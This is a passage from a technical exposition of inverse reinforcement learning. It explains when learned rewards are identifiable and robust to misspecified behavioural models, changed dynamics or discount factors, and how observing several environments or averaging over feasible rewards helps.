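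The lemma carries over to the Boltzmann and MCE models. Each tolerates exactly the demonstrators who behave as the model predicts for a reward within $\varepsilon$ of their own. For example, suppose three actions have rewards 2, 1 and 0. The Boltzmann model can tolerate a demonstrator who chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 if $\varepsilon$ is at least about 0.03, but if the least rewarding action has probability 0.3 and the middle one 0.2, $\varepsilon$ must be at least about 0.47. The optimality model tolerates nothing when $\varepsilon$ is small, because rewards with the same optimal policies can be far apart.

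Ideally, a small error in the policy leads to only a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate call $g$ a $\delta$-perturbation of $f$ if the two models' policies are within $\delta$ of each other under every reward. They prove that $f$ is $\varepsilon$-robust to all $\delta$-perturbations that it can explain if and only if $f$ always maps rewards more than $\varepsilon$ apart to policies more than $\delta$ apart. Otherwise, a demonstrator with one reward could behave as $f$ predicts for a reward more than $\varepsilon$ away, and the analyst would learn the wrong reward.

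No continuous model meets this condition for any $\varepsilon$ below 1 and any positive $\delta$ if all rewards are possible and the distance between policies is Euclidean. This is again because of the zero reward. With $\beta = 1$, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with rewards (0.02, 0.01, 0) chooses left, middle and right with probabilities 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330. With rewards ($-0.02$, $-0.01$, 0), the first and last probabilities swap. The two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum, but an error of less than one percentage point in each probability turns one policy into the other. Shrinking the rewards further brings the policies arbitrarily close together.

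Skalse and Abate concede that this example is not too concerning by itself, since few demonstrators are likely to have rewards so close to zero. But requiring the reward function to have a minimum $L_2$ length does not help. Adding 10 to all three rewards in each function gives (10.02, 10.01, 10) and (9.98, 9.99, 10), which are long but lead to the same two policies as before. The theorem applies whenever the possible rewards include all rewards of some fixed length.

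Restricting the length that remains after removing shaping and redistribution does help. If this length lies between two positive limits, then for every $\varepsilon$ there is a $\delta$ small enough to make the Boltzmann model $\varepsilon$-robust. This is because, on this closed and bounded set of standardised rewards, the model is continuous and never sends two different rewards to the same policy, so its inverse is also continuous. The lower limit excludes demonstrators who are nearly indifferent, and the upper limit excludes those who hardly ever make mistakes. For example, if the reward is either 100 times (1, 0.9, 0) or 100 times (1, 0, 0.9), a demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ chooses left more than 99.99% of the time under either reward, although the two are 0.82 apart.

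So the theorem describes what can go wrong near these extremes, not what happens with every demonstrator. A demonstrator with rewards (2, 1, 0) and $\beta = 1$ has probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the analyst sees 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, the learned reward is (1.87, 0.92, 0), which puts the middle reward 49% of the way from the lowest to the highest instead of 50%. An analyst who trusts the behavioural model to within a few percentage points can tell from the recording whether the demonstrator is close to an extreme.

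Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. Their results also cover errors about the environment and the discount factor, and they call these results a serious challenge to using IRL to find out what people prefer. They recommend examining learned rewards carefully and combining IRL with other sources of data.

### Unlimited data and likely rewards

All the exact results assume that the analyst knows the demonstrator's policy perfectly. This assumption strengthens the negative results, because more data cannot remove the errors they describe, but it weakens the positive ones. Skalse and Abate point out that sampling error is itself a perturbation of the policy, so the perturbation results also apply to finite recordings. With the nearly indifferent demonstrator, for example, the analyst would need to record about 60,000 choices for the difference between 0.337 and 0.330 to reach two standard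 errors.

The definition is also a worst-case one. The model fails if a single pair of non-equivalent rewards satisfies $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, even if the analyst would learn an equivalent reward in nearly every other case. The definition does not take into account anything the analyst knows about which rewards are likely.

Skalse and Abate answer both objections by requiring the true and the learned reward to belong to a smaller set, such as rewards that depend only on a few features. All the definitions still make sense under this restriction. The positive results hardly change, since the model is still robust to any demonstrator who behaves, for rewards in the set, like one it was already robust to. The negative results may no longer hold, because the restriction can remove the pairs of rewards that cause the failures.

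The same idea works with a prior over rewards. Suppose the true reward has a 95% prior probability of being in the smaller set, and the algorithm returns a reward from that set whenever one fits. If the model is robust on the set, the learned reward is equivalent to the true one with probability at least 95%. The set might, for example, contain all sparse rewards, which are zero for most transitions. It is hard to choose a set that is small enough to exclude the problematic pairs of rewards but still contains the true reward.

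Prior knowledge can help even when the definition is not satisfied. Suppose the analyst knows that the reward for middle lies exactly halfway between the other two, and observes the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. No such reward fits these probabilities under the Boltzmann model, so the side condition that the model can explain the data fails. But an algorithm that picks the permitted reward with the highest likelihood returns about (0.6, 0.3, 0), which is ORD-equivalent to (2, 1, 0). If the analyst were wrong about middle, the same algorithm would return a reward containing that error, whatever the data.

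The alternative is to improve the behavioural model. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested IRL with many models from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the learned reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the behavioural model from data in a separate step and ran into significant practical difficulties.

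Learning the model and the reward together from the same behaviour is harder still. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that an algorithm that looks for the simplest combination of the two always has degenerate solutions available. In the three-action environment, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with rewards (2, 1, 0) chooses left most often because it is the best action. A demonstrator with rewards ($-2$, $-1$, 0) who favours worse actions to the same degree has exactly the same policy, although left is its worst action. Behaviour alone therefore cannot distinguish the two demonstrators.

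## When the environment or the discount changes

Even with the right behavioural model and unlimited data, an analyst learns the reward only up to an equivalence relation. OPT and ORD are both defined for one transition function $\tau$ and one discount factor $\gamma$, but people often learn a reward to use it in another environment. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of demonstrations collected in a simulator for a machine that must work in the real world, where the dynamics differ and extra constraints may apply.

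Changing the starting distribution does not affect which actions are optimal, and it preserves ORD-equivalence as long as the agent could reach every state from the old distribution. Changing the transition function $\tau$ or the discount $\gamma$ can break both ORD-equivalence and the equivalence based on shared optimal policies.

### A slightly different transition function

Suppose an action leads to each of two states with probability 0.5. S′-redistribution lets the analyst add 100 to the reward for reaching one state and subtract 100 from the reward for reaching the other, because the action's expected reward stays the same. If the probabilities become 0.51 and 0.49, the same change adds $0.51 \times 100 - 0.49 \times 100 = 2$ to the expected reward. Using 10,000 instead of 100 adds 200. The demonstrations don't limit how large this amount can be, so after any change in the probabilities,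 however small, some reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly will make the action the best or the worst choice in the new environment.

If an outcome never occurred in the old environment, its reward can take any value. In the two-state environment, going from $s_1$ always succeeds, so the analyst could learn reward A with an extra $-1000$ for trying to go and remaining in $s_1$. If going from $s_1$ fails 1% of the time in a new environment, the learned expected reward for going is $-10$, and an agent that optimises the learned reward stays in $s_1$ forever. Its return under A is 0, the lowest possible, when it could have been 0.99.

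Skalse and Abate prove that if $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ differ in even a single state, two rewards can fit the same behaviour under $\tau_1$ and have different optimal policies under $\tau_2$. This holds for every behavioural model whose predictions are unaffected by S′-redistribution, which includes all three standard ones. Whatever the demonstrator does, the worst-case STARC distance under $\tau_2$ between two rewards that fit is 1, the maximum. This is because we can add $k$ times a redistribution that matters under $\tau_2$ to one copy of a reward that fits, and subtract it from another. As $k$ grows, the redistribution dominates and the two copies become almost exact opposites.

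### Rewards that ignore the next state

If the reward may depend only on the state and the action, the analyst can no longer redistribute reward across next states. That rules out the examples above, but other ambiguity remains. In the two-state environment, four rewards of this form fitted the MCE demonstrator, and all gave the same ranking of policies. Suppose we swap the effects of the two actions in $s_1$, so that "stay" takes the agent to $s_2$ and "go" leaves it in $s_1$.

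| Reward that fits the demonstrator | Return from moving to $s_2$ and staying there | Return from remaining in $s_1$ | True return of the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going is worth 0 (reward A) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rewards in each state sum to 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Logarithmic reward | −1.11 | −1.07 | 0 |
| Staying is worth 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The reward in the last row gives 1 for choosing "go" in $s_1$ because that action used to lead to $s_2$. It no longer does, but the agent still chooses it and receives the 1. Rewarding the action instead of the arrival in $s_2$ made no difference to the ranking of policies in the old environment, but in the new one it affects whether the agent gets all of the true reward or none of it.

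The formula for these rewards shows where the trouble comes from. They differ by terms of the form $v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau_1}[v(S')]$, which contain the old transition probabilities. Under $\tau_2$ the harmless term would be $v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau_2}[v(S')]$, so what is left over is

$$\gamma\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\tau_2}[v(S')] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau_1}[v(S')]\bigr),$$

and $v$ can be as large as one likes. Potential shaping in its original form pays $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ for the state the agent actually reaches, so it remains harmless under any $\tau$.

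For some pairs of environments the leftover term does no damage. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, asks when two transition functions give the same optimal actions for every reward. Write $\tau_{s,a}$ for the row of next-state probabilities after action $a$ in $s$, and $e_s$ for the row with 1 at $s$ and 0 elsewhere. For rewards on states and actions, $\tau$ and $\tau'$ have this property exactly when a single invertible matrix $L$, whose rows each sum to 1, satisfies

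$$\tau'_{s,a}\,L = \tau_{s,a} + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\, e_s (L - I) \quad \text{for all } s, a.$$

Multiplying the state values in the first environment by $L$ gives those in the second. Here is a pair of such environments for $\gamma = 0.5$, with the probability of ending up in $s_2$ after each action.

| | Stay in $s_1$ | Go from $s_1$ | Stay in $s_2$ | Go from $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
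| Second environment | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |

As a check, suppose these four actions have the rewards 0, $-0.5$, 0.625 and 1. The states then have values 0 and 1 in the first environment, and 0 and 1.25 in the second. In both environments, the two actions in each state are equally good.

If two rewards on states and actions are equivalent under OPT (the same optimal policies) or ORD (the same ordering of policies) in one such environment, they are equivalent in the same sense in the other. OPT equivalence carries over because each reward keeps its optimal actions. ORD equivalence also carries over, because the two rewards differ only by scaling and by a reward under which all actions tie, and any reward that makes all actions tie in one environment does so in the other.

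But such pairs are rare. With $n$ states, $m$ actions in each and no transition probability equal to zero, Batra shows that the transition functions equivalent to a given one form a family of $n(n-1)$ dimensions, while the space of all transition functions has $mn(n-1)$. A random change to the environment would almost never produce an equivalent one. If rewards may depend on the next state, the optimal actions for all rewards determine the transition function $\tau$ exactly in every state with at least two actions. The proof uses a reward that averages 0 under one set of probabilities and a nonzero value under the other, as in the example with 0.5 and 0.51.

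### A different discount factor

Potential shaping depends on $\gamma$ instead of $\tau$. Shaping carried out with $\gamma_1$ looks like this to an agent that discounts with $\gamma_2$:

$$\gamma_1 \Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \bigl(\gamma_2 \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\bigr) + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\Phi(s').$$

The bracket is ordinary shaping for $\gamma_2$ and changes nothing. The last term is a real reward, which the agent collects at every step.

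Shaping reward A with a potential of 20 in $s_2$ and $\gamma_1 = 0.5$ gives a reward of 0 for staying in $s_1$, 10 for going from it, $-9$ for staying in $s_2$ and $-20$ for going from it. At $\gamma = 0.5$, "go, then stay" still returns $10 - 9 = 1$ and "always stay" returns 0. At $\gamma = 0.6$, "go, then stay" returns $10 - 13.5 = -3.5$, so an agent that starts in $s_1$ stays there, and in $s_2$ the better action is now to leave. Both actions are wrong under A, where "go, then stay" is still optimal and returns 1.5.

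Skalse and Abate prove the general result for any model whose predictions potential shaping does not change. If $\gamma_1 \ne \gamma_2$, rewards that fit the same behaviour need not have the same optimal policies at $\gamma_2$, and the worst-case distance is again 1. This holds in every environment except those where no action affects the next state, because there the agent never has to choose between a small reward soon and a larger one later.

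They remark that both results may surprise readers, because a nearly correct $\tau$ or $\gamma$ does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. It would if something kept the invisible part of the reward small. An algorithm that happened to return A would work in all of the new environments above, but the theorems show that the demonstrations give no reason to prefer A to its rivals. Success after the change therefore depends on the analyst's conventions or prior knowledge.

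### Learning with the wrong environment in mind

An analyst may also get $\tau$ wrong while learning the reward. Suppose the demonstrator acts under $\tau_2$, but the analyst believes it acts under $\tau_1$, and both otherwise follow the same standard model. It makes no difference which environment we use to judge the result.

Two true rewards that differ by a redistribution for $\tau_2$ produce the same behaviour, but if the redistribution is large enough, they are not equivalent under $\tau_1$. The learned reward must then be wrong for at least one of them. Under $\tau_2$, the rewards the analyst might learn from one recording are not all equivalent, because they include some reward $R$ and every reward that differs from $R$ by a redistribution for $\tau_1$. The same argument works for a wrong $\gamma$, with shaping in place of redistribution.

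A wrong discount factor can also mislead without any huge hidden numbers. Suppose a demonstrator gets a penalty of 2 for going from $s_1$ to $s_2$, a reward of 1 for each step spent staying in $s_2$, and 0 for everything else. With $\gamma = 0.9$, being in $s_2$ is worth 10, so going is worth $-2 + 9 = 7$ and the demonstrator goes. An analyst who knows every reward except the penalty, but assumes $\gamma = 0.5$, thinks $s_2$ is worth only 2 and concludes that the penalty can be at most 1. Similarly, physicians who look further ahead than a health researcher assumes will seem to mind the immediate risks of a treatment less than they do.

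Skalse and Abate mention an algorithm by Viano and colleagues (2021) that is designed to be more robust to errors about the dynamics. No algorithm can distinguish, from behaviour alone, between reward functions that produce the same behaviour, though it can avoid choosing extreme ones.

### Agreement in every environment

One could instead require two rewards to rank policies the same way under every transition function. Rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling meet this requirement, since only redistribution depends on $\tau$, but some other pairs meet it too. Skalse gave an example in 2025, of the same kind as the pair that EPIC wrongly separates.

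Let $R_1$ give 1 if an action $a$ leads from $s_0$ to the first of two chosen states, $\varepsilon$ (between 0 and 1) if it leads to the second, and 0 for every other transition. Let $R_2$ swap the 1 and the $\varepsilon$. If $a$ leads to these states with probabilities $p$ and $q$, then

$$J_1(\pi) = \eta^\pi(s_0,a)\,(p + \varepsilon q), \qquad J_2(\pi) = \eta^\pi(s_0,a)\,(\varepsilon p + q).$$

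Both brackets are positive unless $p = q = 0$, and in that case all policies tie under both rewards. The two rankings therefore agree for every $\tau$.

Shaping and scaling cannot turn one reward function into the other. Any other action in $s_0$ has reward 0 under both, so the shaping term $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s_0)$ would have to be 0 for every $s'$. Taking $s' = s_0$ gives $\Phi(s_0) = 0$, so $\Phi$ is 0 everywhere. Scaling alone by some $c$ would require $\varepsilon = c$ and $1 = c\,\varepsilon$, which is impossible for $\varepsilon$ below 1. In each environment the returns differ by a positive factor, but that factor depends on $\tau$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is 0.1 if $a$ always leads to the first state and 10 if it always leads to the second.

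The trick depends on $a$ being the only action available in $s_0$. Suppose another action there earned 0.5 under both rewards and led to the same next state as $a$. Then $R_1$ would favour $a$ and $R_2$ would favour the other action whenever that next state was the first one.

Skalse leaves open exactly which rewards rank policies alike under all transition functions, and which have the same optimal policies under all of them. He also asks how hard it is to decide whether two given rewards have the same optimal policies under every transition function. If they don't, a single transition function is enough to prove it, because one can find each reward's optimal policies under it in polynomial time. The problem is therefore in co-NP, but he does not know whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

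He conjectured that if two rewards have the same optimal policies under every $\tau$, they also order policies the same way under every $\tau$, unless their optimal policies do not depend on $\tau$ at all. This is plausible because changing $\tau$ can turn an action into a lottery over next states. The points where the best choice switches from one lottery to another reveal the sizes of rewards, which cannot be determined from the optimal policies of a single environment.

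In 2026 a reader objected that this works only for actions that are optimal somewhere, since two rewards could agree on all of those actions and still differ in how they rank two actions that are never optimal. The following example illustrates this with two states and $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Action (available in both states) | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 in $s_1$, 1 in $s_2$ | 0 in $s_1$, 1 in $s_2$ |
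| Right | 0 in $s_1$, 1 in $s_2$ | 0 in $s_1$, 1 in $s_2$ |
| Up | −100 | −200 |
| Down | −200 | −100 |

An agent that uses only left and right never gets a negative reward, and no state is worth more than $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Going up or down is therefore worth at most $-100 + 0.9 \times 10 = -91$, so neither is optimal under any $\tau$. The two rewards are identical for left and right, so they have the same optimal policies under every transition function. Whether left or right is better depends on which is more likely to lead to $s_2$, so Skalse's exception does not apply. But the policy that always goes up has a return of $-1000$ under the first reward and $-2000$ under the second, and the policy that always goes down has the reverse. The two rewards therefore order policies differently in every environment, and the conjecture as stated is false.

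Excluding policies that can never be optimal, as the reader suggested, is not enough if the exception is taken literally. Suppose one action always earns 0. Two others earn 0 if they lead to $s_1$, but if they lead to $s_2$, one loses 10 and the other loses 1. A second reward swaps the 10 and the 1. Since the agent can always get 0, an action is optimal exactly when it has no chance of a loss, so the same actions are optimal under both rewards. Each risky action is optimal in some environments, so neither is excluded. But where both lead to $s_2$ half the time, the two rewards rank them in opposite orders.

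Skalse seems to have had rewards of this type in mind for his exception. His example is two rewards that are never positive and are 0 for the same transitions, and he writes that they have the same optimal policies for all transition functions. That claim needs a further condition, such as that every state has an action that always earns 0. Without it, rewards of $(-1,-2)$ and $(-2,-1)$ for two actions in a single state would fit his description, although they make different actions optimal. The amended conjecture may still hold once the exception covers such cases.

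### Demonstrations from several environments

Observing a demonstrator in two environments may be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. This is the most one can hope for, because adding a constant to the reward never affects behaviour. Suppose an MCE demonstrator has the same reward, defined on states and actions, in both environments, and the analyst knows $\tau$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ for each. Each policy determines the reward up to an unknown function $v$ of the state, which can differ between the two environments. The two expressions for the reward must agree at every state and action, which gives $|S||A|$ equations in $2|S|$ unknowns.

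Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under certain conditions, observing an expert in two environments or under two discount factors determines the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced those conditions with one that is easy to check and also necessary. The matrix of the equations must have rank $2|S| - 1$, which leaves only the constant undetermined.

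The two-state environment meets this condition if the analyst sees the demonstrator at $\gamma = 0.5$ and again at $\gamma = 0.9$. Any two rewards that fit both policies differ by a term that is shaping for both discount factors:

$$w_1(s) - 0.5\,\mathbb{E}[w_1(S')] = w_2(s) - 0.9\,\mathbb{E}[w_2(S')].$$

Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the amounts by which $w_1$ and $w_2$ are higher in $s_2$ than in $s_1$. Comparing the two actions in one state gives $0.5\,d_1 = 0.9\,d_2$. Comparing actions that lead to the same destination from different states gives $d_1 = d_2$. Both equations hold only if $d_1 = d_2 = 0$, so the two rewards differ by a constant.

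At $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the predicted probability that the demonstrator leaves $s_1$ is 59% under both reward A and the version in which staying is worth 0. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it is 67% under A and 42% under the other reward. Fewer than 20 recorded choices would be enough to make that gap twice the standard error.

Some second environments are much less informative. If $\gamma$ stays at 0.5 and going fails 1% of the time in both states, the rank condition still holds, but the two predictions for $s_1$ differ by only 0.14 percentage points, and the analyst would need about half a million choices to tell them apart. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the rank condition cannot guarantee a usable reward when the analyst has only a finite number of demonstrations. They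 proposed measuring how different two transition functions are by principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines to higher dimensions. If the angles are large enough, a reward learned from two experts carries over to any transition function.

They also give a condition under which a reward learned from one expert carries over to small changes in $\tau$. Skalse and Abate's theorem rules this out for unrestricted rewards, but a reward can carry over when the size of $v$ is limited, because that also limits the leftover term. If $v$ lies between $-10$ and 10, moving 1% of the probability from one next state to another changes the expected reward by at most $0.5 \times 0.01 \times 20 = 0.1$ at $\gamma = 0.5$.

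Rewards that depend on the next state take more data to identify. From each environment, the analyst can learn at most the average reward over next states for each action. With fewer environments than states, some way of redistributing reward across next states therefore has no effect in any of them. Even with unlimited variation in $\tau$, the analyst could not rule out potential shaping, but it is harmless as long as $\gamma$ stays the same.

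Optimal demonstrators reveal the relative sizes of rewards only through the points at which their choices switch. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) considered an experimenter who can choose the transition function. They proved that a small, logarithmic number of experiments recovers the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. A simple case shows why so few are enough. Suppose the experimenter repeatedly offers a choice between the middle-ranked of three outcomes and a lottery over the other two, adjusting the odds each time. Each choice can halve the range of probabilities at which the demonstrator might switch, so ten choices locate the switching point to within 0.001. A labour economist cannot redesign the job market like this. Amin and Singh also studied experimenters who must pick from a fixed list of environments.

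### Planning with an average reward

Often the analyst has only one set of demonstrations but must still act in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli sort the existing approaches by how they treat the feasible set, the set of all rewards that fit the behaviour. The optimistic approach picks any reward in the set and optimises it, but in experiments the resulting policy has often failed to generalise. The cautious approach minimises the worst-case loss, which can be overly conservative and is generally hard to compute. It also requires an arbitrary limit on the rewards, because otherwise the worst-case loss is infinite for every policy.

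They favour minimising the average loss. Let $w(r)$ be the weight given to each reward $r$ in the feasible set, with weights that integrate to 1, and let $\bar r$ be the weighted average reward, or centroid. Because return is linear in the reward,

$$\int w(r)\,\bigl(\max_{\pi'} J_r(\pi') - J_r(\pi)\bigr)\,dr = \text{constant} - J_{\bar r}(\pi).$$

So the policy with the smallest average loss is the optimal policy for $\bar r$, even if the new environment also limits costs.

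For example, a state-only reward makes "go, then stay" optimal exactly when it is at least as high in $s_2$ as in $s_1$. If all such rewards with values between $-1$ and 1 are weighted equally, their centroid is $-1/3$ in $s_1$ and $1/3$ in $s_2$. An optimistic method could pick the zero reward, which gives no guidance in a new environment.

The result depends on the weights. Lazzati and Metelli show that weighting all rewards between $-1$ and 1 equally favours some policies over others. In the two-state environment with rewards on states and actions, "stay in both states" is optimal for 14% of these rewards, and each of the other three deterministic policies for 29%. For each of the three standard behavioural models, they therefore construct weights that make all policies equally likely before any demonstrations are observed. They derive a formula for the centroid in each case and an algorithm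 that provably estimates it efficiently from recorded demonstrations alone. They also use simulations to compare the resulting behaviour with the expert's.

Requiring all policies to be equally likely determines the total weight of each feasible set, but not how that weight is distributed within the set. Once the analyst has seen the policy, only the distribution within that policy's feasible set affects the average. The choice of distribution is therefore still a convention, although a more careful one than picking an arbitrary reward.

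Averaging removes the extreme cases that the theorems use. If $+100$ and $-100$ get equal weight in the redistribution example, they cancel, and moving the probabilities to 0.51 and 0.49 adds nothing to the expected reward. But the true reward may contain such a term. A driver recorded in a simulator without ice never skids, so the recordings are compatible with any reward for skidding. Weights that are symmetric around 0 would make skidding neutral on average, and a car that plans with this average would not try to avoid skidding on an icy road.
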